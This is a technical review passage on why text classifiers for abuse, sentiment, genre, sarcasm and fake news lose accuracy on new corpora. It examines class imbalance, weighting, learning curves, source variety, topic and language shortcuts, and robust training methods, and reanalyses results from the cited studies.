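Studies of whole corpora have produced conflicting results on class balance. According to the literature review in *Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022), some found that corpora with more abuse transfer better, some found the opposite, and one could not confirm any effect. Results were more consistent for size, which seemed to have a limited effect.

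Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, concluded that more positive examples help. They fine-tuned BERT on four Twitter corpora and merged the labels of each into positive (any kind of abuse) and negative. These are the macro F1 scores, with the average target drop for each training corpus:

| Trained on | Tweets | Share positive | Waseem | Davidson | Founta | OLID | Average target drop |
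|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 11,112 | 26% | **87.6** | 53.0 | 58.2 | 59.8 | 31.1 |
| Davidson | 24,783 | 83% | 69.3 | **93.5** | 91.6 | 68.5 | 9.7 |
| Founta | 99,996 | 32% | 60.5 | 75.6 | **93.4** | 74.5 | 16.0 |
| OLID | 14,100 | 33% | 62.7 | 73.1 | 91.6 | **77.4** | 15.7 |

The source drop ranges from 34.6 points, for a model trained on Waseem and tested on Davidson, to −14.2 points (a gain), for one trained on OLID and tested on Founta. Much of this range reflects how hard each corpus is. Even a model trained on OLID scores only 77.4 on OLID, so almost any model looks better on Founta.

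The target drop shrinks as the share of positive examples rises. Davidson has the highest share and the smallest drop, and Waseem the lowest share and the largest drop. But three of the four shares lie between 26% and 33%, so the pattern depends on one unusual corpus at each end. Waseem is also the smallest and narrowest corpus. Twitter users had deleted most of its racist tweets by the time of the study, and 2,910 of the remaining 2,927 positive tweets were sexist. A classifier whose positive examples are almost all sexist tweets would probably transfer badly at any class ratio.

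The table gives better evidence about size. Founta and OLID have nearly the same share of positive tweets, but Founta is seven times as large. On the two corpora that neither model was trained on, the Founta model scores 2.2 points lower than the OLID model on Waseem and 2.5 points higher on Davidson. The extra 86,000 tweets made no consistent difference, which fits the result from the Wikipedia comments. Separating the other factors requires statistical models fitted to many more than these four corpora.

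### Does source imbalance explain the app reviews?

In *Cross-Platform Generalization in E-Commerce App Sentiment Analysis*, Arora, Verma and Singh (2026) make the strong claim that class imbalance in the source corpus causes transfer between two platforms to be asymmetric. They collected about 1.35 million reviews of the Amazon India and Flipkart shopping apps and used the star ratings as sentiment labels. Amazon has 1.6 positive reviews for every negative one, and Flipkart has 5.3. Classifiers trained on Flipkart did well on Amazon, while those trained on Amazon lost 7 to 8 points of macro F1 on Flipkart. The pattern was the same for a linear classifier, a recurrent neural network and a RoBERTa model already trained on tweets. Arora and colleagues therefore advise training on the more imbalanced platform.

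The study's design does not support the conclusion that class imbalance made transfer asymmetric. RoBERTa's training sets were balanced, with 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative reviews from each platform, and the other classifiers used class weights to compensate for imbalance. The asymmetry must therefore have a cause that balancing did not remove.

The Amazon classifiers found only 55% to 60% of Flipkart's negative reviews, which also contradicts the proposed mechanism. On Amazon, 39% of reviews are negative, compared with 16% on Flipkart. A classifier that absorbs Amazon's class frequencies should therefore label too many Flipkart reviews negative and have a high recall on that class.

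Putting RoBERTa's scores in a transfer table suggests a simpler explanation:

| Trained on | Amazon | Flipkart |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | **91.7** | 83.8 |
| Flipkart | 90.5 | **83.4** |

The source drop is 7.9 points from Amazon to Flipkart and −7.2 in the other direction. But the target drops are −0.5 and 1.2 respectively, so training on the target platform would have made little difference in either direction. Flipkart's reviews are apparently harder to classify, perhaps because more of its low ratings come with text that doesn't sound negative. The target drops are approximate, because the in-domain scores come from balanced subsets and the cross-platform scores from the full test sets. The other two classifiers can't be compared this way, because their "in-domain" score is a single score on both platforms combined.

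A better test would train classifiers on each platform at both class ratios, with the same number of reviews, and reweight both test sets to the same class frequencies. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) uses part of this design to compare hate speech detection in 14 languages. It uses about 4,500 hateful texts and as many non-hateful ones per language, so that English and German don't score higher merely because their corpora are larger.

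### Class weighting and resampling

Three common remedies for imbalance change how much each class contributes to training. Undersampling discards examples of the common class, oversampling repeats examples of the rare class, and class weighting multiplies the loss on each example by a weight for its class. The weighted cross-entropy for a text x of class k is:

loss(x, k) = −w_k · ln p(k|x)

If a classifier gives the comment "Stop deleting my edits, you clown" a toxic probability of 0.77 and the annotators labeled it toxic, its ordinary loss is 0.26. With a weight of 4 on the toxic class, the loss is 1.05, the same as the total for four copies of the comment. The optimizer therefore changes the model's parameters more to reduce errors on toxic comments.

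The effect on the output follows from minimising the expected loss. Suppose that a text is toxic with probability p, the classifier outputs q, and the toxic class has weight w while the normal class has weight 1. The expected loss is

−w · p · ln q − (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives:

q / (1 − q) = w · p / (1 − p)

Giving the toxic class a weight of w multiplies its odds by w, so the classifier predicts "toxic" whenever the unweighted probability p is above 1/(1 + w). With w = 4, this threshold is 0.2 instead of 0.5. In theory, class weighting has the same effect as lowering the threshold or changing the class ratio, and it doesn't help the classifier tell the classes apart.

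In practice the equivalence is approximate. A fine-tuned encoder can fit a small training set almost perfectly, so multiplying its near-zero losses by four changes little. Undersampling also discards information. Edwards, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020), in *Go Simple and Pre-Train on Domain-Specific Corpora*, balanced five training sets by cutting every class to the size of the rarest. BERT's macro F1 changed by no more than 2 points on four of them, but it fell from 28 to 20 on the fifth, where the task was to predict which of 20 emojis a tweet contained.

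Within one corpus, weighting the classes can keep macro F1 nearly constant as the class ratio changes. In *SWE2* (2024), a hate speech classifier with weights matched to the class ratio had a steady macro F1 as the number of normal messages per hateful one rose from one to five. Its accuracy rose, as expected when the majority class makes up more of the data.

### Cost-sensitive BERT on new articles

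*Cost-Sensitive BERT for Generalisable Sentence Classification with Imbalanced Data* (Tayyar Madabushi, Kochkina and Castelle, 2020) tested whether resampling and weighting help more on new texts than on familiar ones. The task was to find propaganda in news articles. The training corpus has 16,965 sentences, 28% of them propaganda, and the development set has 2,235 sentences from other articles. Random halves of the training corpus were similar to each other in a statistical test on word frequencies, but the training and development sets were not.

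Without any remedy, BERT had an F1 of 79.5 on held-out training sentences and 58.0 on the development set. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT doesn't generalise well to dissimilar texts. But the two scores appear to use different formulas. The 79.5 matches an average over both classes weighted by their frequency, while the competition that supplied the data scored F1 on the propaganda class alone. Comparing that class in both places gives a very different picture:

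| Training | F1 for propaganda, held-out sentences | F1 for propaganda, new articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.3 | 58.0 |
| With oversampling | 63.0 | 62.8 |

The drop without oversampling is about 2 points, not 21. Oversampling raised the score by 2.7 points on the held-out sentences and 4.7 on the new articles. It may have helped slightly more where the texts differed, though each score is an average of only three runs. On the held-out sentences, oversampling raised recall on propaganda from 55% to 69% but lowered precision from 66% to 58% and recall on other sentences from 89% to 81%, the same kind of trade-off that Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found. Replacing words with synonyms hardly changed the score on the new articles, and deleting random words lowered it by 3.6 points.

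For the competition, the team used class weights instead of oversampling. Of the values they tried, a weight of 4 for propaganda worked best on the development set, although the class ratio alone would suggest 2.6. The resulting classifier placed second among 25 teams, with an F1 of 62.6 on the test articles. Choosing the weight this way required labels for articles outside the training corpus. It would be useful to compare this classifier with an ordinarily trained BERT whose decision threshold was tuned on the same labels. If most of the benefit comes from predicting propaganda more often, tuning the threshold would have worked almost as well without retraining.

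### Generated examples for the rare class

A language model can write new examples of the rare class, which in principle adds information that copies can't. Maulana and Agastya (2026), in *Mitigating Class Imbalance in Indonesian Sarcasm Detection*, had 1,878 training tweets, of which 470 were sarcastic. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write enough sarcastic tweets in the same style to balance the classes, which required about 940. They then tested classifiers on Twitter, Reddit and TikTok. The scores for the two smaller models, one pretrained on Indonesian (IndoBERT) and one on many languages (XLM-R), were:

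| Model | Training data | Twitter | Reddit | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndoBERT-Base | Original | 69.8 | 33.5 | 15.9 |
| IndoBERT-Base | Balanced | 67.4 | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| XLM-R-Base | Original | 59.3 | 21.7 | 13.0 |
| XLM-R-Base | Balanced | 67.7 | 31.4 | 23.8 |

Maulana and Agastya conclude that the generated tweets made the classifiers more robust to a change of platform. Scores rose by about 9 to 11 points in three of the four cross-platform comparisons, but fell by almost 4 points for IndoBERT on Reddit. The team trained the larger models only on balanced data, so their results provide no further evidence.

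The gains are also weak evidence of better sarcasm detection. The study names macro F1 as its metric, but scores as low as 13 only make sense as F1 for the sarcastic class. Labelling every comment sarcastic would give an F1 of 37 on Reddit and 61 on TikTok, where 44% of the test comments are sarcastic. Every classifier in the study scored below these baselines. On TikTok, labelling a random 8% of comments sarcastic would give an F1 of 13, and labelling a random 16% would give 24. XLM-R's whole improvement could therefore come from labelling twice as many comments sarcastic.

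The best model on TikTok had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.42, which also supports this reading. This area is the probability that the classifier ranks a random sarcastic comment above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. Balancing the classes evidently did not teach that model to recognise sarcasm on TikTok. To show that generated examples help more than plain copies of the original tweets, an experiment would have to compare the two and report a metric that doesn't depend on the classification threshold.

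### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a score changes with the number of training examples. Edwards and colleagues measured BERT's in-domain macro F1 on random samples of five corpora:

| Task (classes) | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2) | 54 | 78 | 83 | 85 | 85 | 88 (28,000) |
| News topics (4) | 39 | 83 | 88 | 88 | 90 | 94 (114,828) |
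| Sentiment of tweets (3) | 30 | 40 | 53 | 54 | 58 | 60 (5,937) |
| Newsgroup topics (20) | 4 | 11 | 42 | 59 | 67 | 70 (11,231) |
| Emojis in tweets (20) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 28 (500,000) |

On film reviews, BERT gained 29 points between 200 and 1,000 training examples, but only 5 more from the next 27,000. With 20 classes, the gains come later because 1,000 examples are only about 50 per class. At 200 examples, BERT scored lower on average than fastText, a much simpler classifier, when fastText used word vectors learned from similar texts.

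Recent learning curves flatten in the same way. In *SeaAlert* (2026), which classifies the severity of simulated distress calls from ships, RoBERTa levelled off at a macro F1 of 73 to 74 after training on about half of the data. Arora and colleagues gained less than 0.3 points by tripling RoBERTa's training set from 20,000 to 60,000 app reviews.

*Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (2026) offers an explanation for the flattening. When the task was to identify diagnoses from hospital notes, 1,000 examples were enough for the classifier to pick out the important medical terms. Further examples mostly helped it discard words unrelated to the diagnosis. Tasks with more of these noise words had flatter curves and lower accuracy.

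Cross-domain learning curves have far fewer points. The two subsampling experiments on abuse detection each tested two training sizes, and cross-domain scores barely changed from 10,000 to 30,000 comments in one or from 14,000 to 33,000 in the other. Calderon and colleagues found that more data raised both in-domain and cross-domain scores and left the average drop about the same. These results are compatible if a classifier is still learning the task when the corpus is small, so that more data helps in every domain, and learns mainly about its own corpus as the corpus grows further.

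### More examples or more sources

A simple model shows why extra examples from one source eventually stop helping in a new domain. Suppose that a classifier estimates how strongly some word indicates toxicity. The true strength varies between sources with variance τ², and random noise adds an error with variance σ²/m to an estimate from m examples. If the classifier averages the estimates from K sources with m examples each, and the target is another source of the same general kind, the expected squared error on the target is:

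error = τ² + τ²/K + σ²/(K · m)

The first term reflects how the target differs from the average source, and no amount of source data can remove it. The second shrinks only with more sources, and the third shrinks with the total number of examples. For τ² = 1 and σ² = 1,000, the errors are:

| Sources | Examples per source | Total examples | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
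| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.2 |

In this example, 1,000 texts from ten sources are as good as 10,000 from one. With a single source, the error cannot fall below 2, however many texts the annotators label. The benefit of using several sources depends on the sources resembling the target to some degree and on their annotators following similar rules.

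Antypas and Camacho-Collados tested the value of variety on 13 hate speech corpora from Twitter. They compared a model trained on the best single corpus with one trained on an equally large mixture of all the corpora, and with one trained on everything. The first three columns of scores are averages over 12 test sets. The last two leave out one test set, on prejudice against East Asians:

| Model | All 58,213 tweets | Small mixture | Best single corpus | Small mixture, 11 test sets | Best single corpus, 11 test sets |
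|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 70.1 | 68.6 | 58.3 | 70.0 | 62.4 |
| TimeLMs | 70.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| RoBERTa | 69.7 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 63.9 |
| BERT | 67.9 | 61.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 | 60.6 |

(BERTweet and TimeLMs are models pretrained on tweets. The mixture had 5,290 tweets for BERTweet, 2,098 for BERT and 1,146 for the other two.)

Over all 12 test sets, every model scored higher when trained on the mixture than on the single corpus, and Antypas and Camacho-Collados attribute this to the mixture's diversity. However, unlike the single corpora, the mixture also had equal numbers of hateful and other tweets. This balance matters most on the East Asian test set, where 97% of tweets are hateful. Labelling every tweet hateful gives a macro F1 of 49 there, and models trained on the mixture scored 49 to 54, while those trained on a single corpus scored 10 to 20. Without that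 test set, the mixture's advantage disappears for TimeLMs and RoBERTa, shrinks to 2 points for BERT, and remains large only for BERTweet.

The comparison also favours the mixture because the mixture includes training tweets from every test corpus, so its scores are partly in-domain. Only one test set, an extra 171 tweets from 2022, was new to all the models. The mixture beat the single corpus on it by 10 to 25 points, which suggests that variety or balance helps. But the mixture also beat the full training set on these tweets, by 22 points for RoBERTa, although the full set is at least as varied. Balance could explain this, but so could chance, because only 20 of the 171 tweets are hateful.

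*Hate Speech Detection Using Cross-Platform Social Media Data In English and German* (2024) found that adding training data from other platforms improved F1, while adding more from the same platform had no consistent benefit. A controlled test of whether the number of sources affects transfer would hold size and class ratio fixed, vary only the number of sources, and use no training data from the test corpus.

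Variety within a single source matters too. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko sorted the Wikipedia comments by topic and trained BERT on one group of topics at a time, keeping size and class ratio fixed. When all the training comments were about running Wikipedia, the classifier wrongly flagged many normal tweets, apparently because it had learned to treat anything unlike Wikipedia business as toxic. They then removed such comments from the full corpus:

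| Test texts | Full corpus | Without normal comments on Wikipedia business | Without any comments on Wikipedia business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive tweets, accuracy | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Hateful tweets, accuracy | 62 | 67 | 65 |
| Sexist tweets, accuracy | 26 | 30 | 28 |
| Racist tweets, accuracy | 35 | 40 | 32 |
| Normal tweets, accuracy | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| All tweets, macro F1 | 89 | 91 | 90 |
| Wikipedia comments, macro F1 | 89 | 89 | 89 |

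Removing only the normal comments on these topics improved accuracy on every class of tweets. A change in class ratio can't explain this, since it would have raised accuracy on the offensive tweets and lowered it on the normal ones. Removing all comments on these topics, 54% of the corpus, helped on every class except racist tweets and did not lower the in-domain score. The gains were small, but annotating those comments had not measurably improved either score.

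Developers can check whether more data from the same source would improve transfer by training on a quarter, a half and all of their corpus, at a fixed class ratio, and testing each model on a few hundred labelled target texts. If recall on the target texts is still rising for every class, more examples from the same source are worth labelling. If it has levelled off, it is probably better to label texts from another source instead.

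## Topic words and other shortcuts that fail in a new corpus

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the source corpus but not in general. The Wikipedia classifier that flagged normal tweets because they weren't about Wikipedia's business had probably learned a shortcut. Controlled experiments show that topic and language can each become a shortcut and lower scores when nothing else changes. Fake news classifiers show much larger drops, but the effect of shortcuts there is hard to separate from the effects of changes in prevalence, text length and labelling.

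### Why average loss rewards shortcuts

Suppose we train a fake news classifier on equal numbers of fake and real articles. In the source domain, the word "video" appears in 95% of fake articles and 5% of real ones. In the target domain, it appears in half of each. A classifier that used only this word would be right on 95% of source articles and 50% of target articles. Suppose also that an article's content predicts the correct class 80% of the time in both domains, independently of the word.

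A classifier that fits the source perfectly adds up the evidence in log-odds. Content counts for ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, and the word counts for ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The average cross-entropy and accuracy are:

| Classifier uses | Source loss | Source accuracy | Target loss | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 0.50 | 80 | 0.50 | 80 |
| Word only | 0.20 | 95 | 1.52 | 50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 95 | 1.16 | 50 |

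A classifier that uses the topic word as well as the content has a loss two thirds lower in the source domain than one that uses the content alone. But when the word and the content predict different labels, the classifier follows the word, so its accuracy in the target domain falls to chance.

Gradient descent finds this solution even if it starts from the content-only classifier. Let v be the weight on the word, which is 0 at the start. The derivative of the loss with respect to v is the average probability given to the wrong class, here 0.32, times the share of texts where the word misleads minus the share where it helps:

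source: 0.32 · (0.05 − 0.95) = −0.29
target: 0.32 · (0.50 − 0.50) = 0

Raising v lowers the source loss, so the optimizer raises it. This would not lower the target loss, but training uses no target data.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows that a classifier can rely on a shortcut, such as a topic word, even when the content is perfectly reliable. In a linear example with a perfect stable feature, the shortcut had larger values, which also made the gradients for its weights larger. Ordinary training favours the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, which in this example relied on the shortcut where it worked and overfitted to the training examples where the shortcut failed.

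### Genre classifiers that learn topics

A genre classifier should recognise a review or a news report whatever its topic. But if most of the instructional texts in its training corpus are about software, words like "server" and "file" also predict that genre. *BERT Goes Off-Topic* (Roussinov and Sharoff, 2023) measured this effect for six genres and 25 topics.

They fitted a topic model to a separate collection of web pages and used it to score every text in their genre corpus on each topic. For sport, for example, they trained one classifier on the texts in each genre that scored highest on sport and another on those that scored lowest. They tested both on other texts about sport. The difference between the two classifiers' scores is a target drop, and neither prevalence nor corpus size can explain it, because the training sets had the same size and equal numbers of texts from each genre.

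The remedy was to generate the missing combinations of topic and genre. Roussinov and Sharoff extracted about ten topic words from each of a set of unlabelled target texts. For each genre, they trained a small language model to turn such words into a text of that genre, using only the off-topic training texts. They then added one synthetic text for every original one. These are the average F1 scores for RoBERTa-large:

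| Training texts per genre | Trained on the topic | Trained off the topic | Off the topic, plus synthetic texts | Share of drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 58.1 | 24% |
| 100 | 91.0 | 61.2 | 65.1 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 | 81.7 | 18% |

Topic control was necessary for the gain. With 1,000 texts per genre, synthetic texts built from random off-topic keywords left the score at 78.6, and shuffling the genre labels of the synthetic texts also removed the benefit. The gain varied widely by topic. The score rose from 62.3 to 79.1 on software but fell on 8 of the 25 topics, including business, where it went from 93.8 to 88.5. The generators worked poorly where a genre had hardly any texts on a topic, which is where the classifier most needed new examples.

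Each genre in this corpus comes from a single source, such as Amazon for reviews and StackExchange for instructions. RoBERTa-large may therefore have learned to recognise the website as well as the genre, although the team removed numbers and punctuation to make this harder. Its on-topic score of 94.9 was even slightly above human raters' 93. If website style helps, it helps on every topic, so the true effect of a topic change on genre recognition could be larger than 16 points.

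Language models can also pick up topic shortcuts from examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, gave language models five example texts and asked them which of two genres another text belonged to. GPT-4o was right 90.4% of the time when the examples shared that text's topic and 68.8% when they didn't. Detailed instructions to judge style and purpose and ignore topic raised the off-topic score to 76.0%. Users can name the shortcut to avoid in a prompt, which isn't possible in ordinary fine-tuning on labelled texts. Each percentage is based on 250 texts, and the models are now two years old.

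### Language as a shortcut

Class imbalance within parts of a corpus can create a shortcut, even when every class is equally common overall. In *Understanding the effects of language-specific class imbalance in multilingual fine-tuning*, Jung and van der Plas (2024) built a language inference corpus in which half of the French examples were entailments and a sixth were contradictions. In English, these shares were reversed. Labels and languages were both balanced across the whole corpus.

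A classifier trained on this corpus can lower its loss by recognising the language. By Bayes' rule, being French multiplies the odds of entailment against contradiction by three, and being English divides them by three. Every French word therefore becomes weak evidence of entailment. Jung and van der Plas did the same with Amazon reviews in six languages, where three languages had mostly high star ratings and three had mostly low ones. They tested multilingual BERT on balanced test sets:

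| Training corpus | Accuracy, inference | Accuracy, reviews | Language identified, inference | Language identified, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced within each language | 81.0 | 58.0 | 61.5 | 61.3 |
| Imbalanced within each language | 78.3 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 84.7 |
| Imbalanced, weighted by language | 79.5 | 56.9 | 58.5 | 70.9 |

The last two columns show how often a simple classifier could identify the language of a test text from BERT's summary vector. The imbalance made languages much easier to tell apart. It also shifted predictions in the expected direction. The model gave one star to 27% of the German, English and Chinese reviews but 14% of the French, Spanish and Japanese ones, although the true share was 20% in both groups.

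Ordinary class weights would do nothing here, because the classes are balanced overall. Jung and van der Plas calculated the weights within each language instead. If n_l texts are in language l, n_cl of them have label c, and there are C labels, the weight is:

w_cl = n_l / (C · n_cl)

A one-star review gets a weight of 3.0 in French, where 6.7% of reviews have one star, and 0.6 in German, where 33.3% do. Weighting reviews this way recovered about half of the lost accuracy for multilingual BERT and most of it for XLM-R.

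Accuracy fell by less than three points, even with a strong imbalance that was absent from the test set. A target with the opposite imbalance would have lowered accuracy more. The same problem can arise whenever developers merge corpora with different class ratios, because the website or platform then predicts the label. Adding sources to improve transfer may therefore create a new shortcut unless developers also balance the classes within each source.

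### Fake news recognised by its publisher

ISOT is a popular fake news corpus on which classifiers routinely score above 98. It contains 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Since no publisher appears in both classes, a classifier can do well by recognising house style. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited the corpus with three controls:

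- **Metadata.** Verma excluded the subject field, because the two classes have no subjects in common. A classifier given only this field had a perfect F1.
- **Source name.** Verma deleted the name "Reuters", which appears in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones.
- **Duplicates.** Verma removed repeated articles before splitting the corpus. Otherwise, 19.4% of test articles also occurred word for word in the training set.

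Deleting the source name and the duplicates lowered a logistic regression model's F1 on the fake class only from 99.4 to 98.1. The model still scored 92.6 after Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights. These included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of newswire reports, and "video" and "featured", which are typical of web pages. The difference in style is spread over so many words that deleting a list of them doesn't remove it.

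Verma then fine-tuned DistilBERT on the cleaned corpus and tested it in three ways. In the topic-shift test, the training articles were mostly about US politics. The real test articles were world news, and the fake ones came from three subject categories that were also absent from training.

| Test articles | Share fake | Validation F1 | Test F1 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.1% | 99.92 | 99.93 | 1.000 |
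| Later dates | 11.3% | 99.56 | 99.22 | 1.000 |
| Other subjects | 11.9% | 99.95 | 25.92 | 0.965 |

Validation F1 was highest in the test where DistilBERT failed. The pattern held over five random seeds, with validation F1 averaging 99.99 and test F1 averaging 25.8. Without target labels, validation articles have to come from the source, where the shortcut still works. The test on later articles didn't reveal the problem either, probably because the publishers kept their styles.

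In the topic-shift test, DistilBERT recognised 99.9% of the fake articles but only about 23% of the real ones. It may have learned to recognise only Reuters reports on US politics as real and treated everything else as fake. The prevalence of fake articles also fell. To separate the two effects, Verma resampled the test articles until 46.1% were fake, which raised F1 to 68.9. By this calculation, the lower prevalence accounts for 43 points of the 74-point drop in F1. If the change in prevalence is applied first, however, it accounts for only about 0.1 points. Low prevalence reduced F1 so much only because DistilBERT labelled most of the real articles as fake.

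DistilBERT still ranked most fake articles above most real ones (ROC-AUC 0.965). With the best threshold, its F1 would have been 80.2, but finding that threshold requires target labels. A linear classifier based on word counts scored 80.7 without any adjustment. In this case the more powerful model was the worse choice for new subjects, although Verma tested only one transformer.

Finally, Verma trained the classifiers on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by the fact-checking website PolitiFact. DistilBERT had a ROC-AUC of 0.569, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. DistilBERT and the two linear models were less accurate than a classifier that always answers "real".

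The LIAR result shows that a high score on ISOT doesn't prove that a model can judge truth, but it doesn't show how much of the fall is due to shortcuts. LIAR's statements average 18 tokens and ISOT's articles 415, as Verma acknowledges. The labels also differ, since ISOT labels articles by publisher and LIAR labels each statement individually. Without a model trained on LIAR, the target drop is unknown, so the statements may just be hard to judge from their wording. The topic-shift test is better evidence of a shortcut because its articles are similar in length to the training articles and labelled by the same rule. A test using true and false articles from the same publishers would be better still.

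A high score from a simple classifier can be an early warning that a corpus contains shortcuts. In *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?* (Sikosana, 2026), linear models based on short sequences of words and characters reached a macro F1 of 99.7 on a COVID-19 corpus that takes its false items from fact-checking sources and its true ones from news publishers. On another COVID-19 corpus, CONSTRAINT, a linear model scored 95.7 and an ensemble of five small neural networks scored 92.7. These results show that surface wording is enough to separate the classes in both corpora, though some of that wording may be a legitimate sign of misinformation. The study did not test transformers or measure how well a model trained on one corpus performs on the other.

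### Was article length the shortcut in Urdu news?

The lopsided Urdu result from *When Benchmarks Mislead*, mentioned earlier, may also involve a shortcut. XLM-R scored an F1 of 77.1 when trained on the Notri-Fact corpus and tested on the Ax-to-Grind corpus, but only 0.5 with the corpora swapped. The model trained on Ax-to-Grind labelled 99.7% of the Notri-Fact articles fake, although only half were.

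The score of 0.5 overstates this failure. The study reports it as macro F1, but the published counts imply that it is the F1 of the "real" class alone. The "fake" class had an F1 of about 67, so macro F1 was about 34. The model was still useless on Notri-Fact, since a classifier that labels everything "fake" would score 33.

The author attributes the failure to article length. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. Notri-Fact articles average 160 to 170 words in both classes, so a classifier that had learned to treat long articles as fake would label nearly all of them fake. The result fits this explanation, but two other findings in the study weaken it.

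To test whether the model relied on article length, the author cut all Ax-to-Grind articles to at most 50 words and retrained the model. Its in-domain score fell only from 92.9 to 92.2, so it hardly needed the extra length. The test is inconclusive, because many real articles are shorter than 50 words and the shortened fake ones were still longer on average. The original model could also have relied on length even if other features would have worked equally well. Testing the retrained model on Notri-Fact would have been more informative, but the author tested it only on Ax-to-Grind.

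The same collapse occurred where article length could hardly have caused it. XLM-R trained on WELFake, an English fake news corpus, scored 0.6 on ISOT. Fake articles in WELFake are only 1.3 times as long as real ones, and the model received just the first 256 tokens of articles that average 1,127. Most inputs in both classes were therefore the same length. Differences between publishers are a more likely cause, and they may have contributed in Urdu too, because Ax-to-Grind's real articles come from news websites while its fake ones come from fact-checking sites and social media.

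Different labelling rules probably explain little of the collapse in the Urdu scores. Notri-Fact's annotation is poorly documented, but a model trained on its labels scored 77.1 on Ax-to-Grind, which would be very unlikely if the two corpora used "fake" in unrelated ways. One could measure how much length matters by training a model on Ax-to-Grind articles selected so that both classes have the same distribution of lengths, then testing it on Notri-Fact. Reporting ROC-AUC as well as F1 would show whether the model could no longer rank articles or only had the wrong threshold.

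### Training methods meant to discourage shortcuts

If a shortcut is stronger in one source than in another, comparing the sources during training can expose it. Suppose a token agrees with the label in 70% of texts from one source and 90% from another. The best weight for the token is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in the first source and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, so no single weight suits both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises such features. If L_e is the loss on source e, and w is a number that multiplies all of the classifier's scores, IRM minimises

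Σ_e [ L_e + λ · (dL_e/dw)² ], with the derivative taken at w = 1

The penalty is zero only if making the classifier more or less confident would not improve its fit to any source. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on book reviews, news articles and film plots. They created the shortcuts themselves and reversed each one in the target. IRM was more accurate there than ordinary training in all nine experiments, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points in-domain. These results may not carry over to real domain shifts, because few real shortcuts reverse completely, and the team trained only a classification layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT. They note that earlier studies of IRM on naturally different text domains found little or no consistent benefit.

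Harkare and colleagues proposed a method called attribution-guided masking, which looks for shortcuts in individual texts. For each training text, it does the following:

1. RoBERTa classifies the text, and the usual cross-entropy loss is calculated from its output.
2. Each token gets an attribution score: the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's final vector, multiplied by that vector and summed over its 768 numbers. This estimates how much the loss depends on the vector.
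3. The method flags the quarter of the tokens with the largest scores, ignoring their signs.
4. It adds a penalty to the loss, equal to 0.1 times the average squared score of the flagged tokens. For two flagged tokens with scores of 0.6 and −0.4, the penalty is 0.1 · (0.36 + 0.16)/2 = 0.026.
5. In the full version, it also replaces the flagged tokens with plausible alternatives. If the predicted label stays the same, a second penalty pulls the summary vectors of the two texts together.

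The method does not check whether a flagged token is specific to one domain. In "a terrible film", it would probably flag "terrible", which is the word a sentiment classifier should use. The penalty therefore discourages reliance on any small set of tokens, whether or not they are shortcuts.

The team compared the method with IRM and two other approaches that use several source domains. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) concentrates on the source domain with the highest loss. Fish, a gradient alignment method, favours updates that lower the loss in several domains at once. Every method trained RoBERTa on three of the four sentiment domains and was tested on the remaining one. The table gives F1 on the target, next to the best result from plain RoBERTa trained on one source:

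| Target | Plain RoBERTa, best single source | DRO | Fish | IRM | Attribution-guided masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.9 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 88.1 | 90.3 |
| Product reviews | 93.8 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Hotel reviews | 90.5 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 88.1 |
| Tweets | 71.0 | 70.3 | 70.7 | 70.6 | 70.6 |

Fish scored higher than attribution-guided masking on all four targets, but by at most about one point. Harkare and colleagues instead emphasise the gap between source and target F1. On tweets, that gap was 24.4 points for masking, 24.7 for Fish and 24.8 for DRO. The three are not meaningfully different, given a standard deviation across seeds of at least 1.5 points.

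None of the methods clearly beat plain RoBERTa with a well-chosen source. Product reviews were the best single source for the other three targets. Choosing the best source in hindsight gives plain RoBERTa an advantage, but it also learned from only one domain, while the robust methods learned from three. The team reports much smaller gaps for the robust methods than for plain BERT and RoBERTa, but without a comparison to plain RoBERTa trained on the same three domains, the additional sources alone could explain the difference.

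There is some evidence that choosing tokens by attribution matters. When the team chose tokens at random instead, the gap on tweets rose from 24.4 to 26.1 points, an increase of roughly two standard errors. On the three kinds of reviews, random choice did about as well as attribution.

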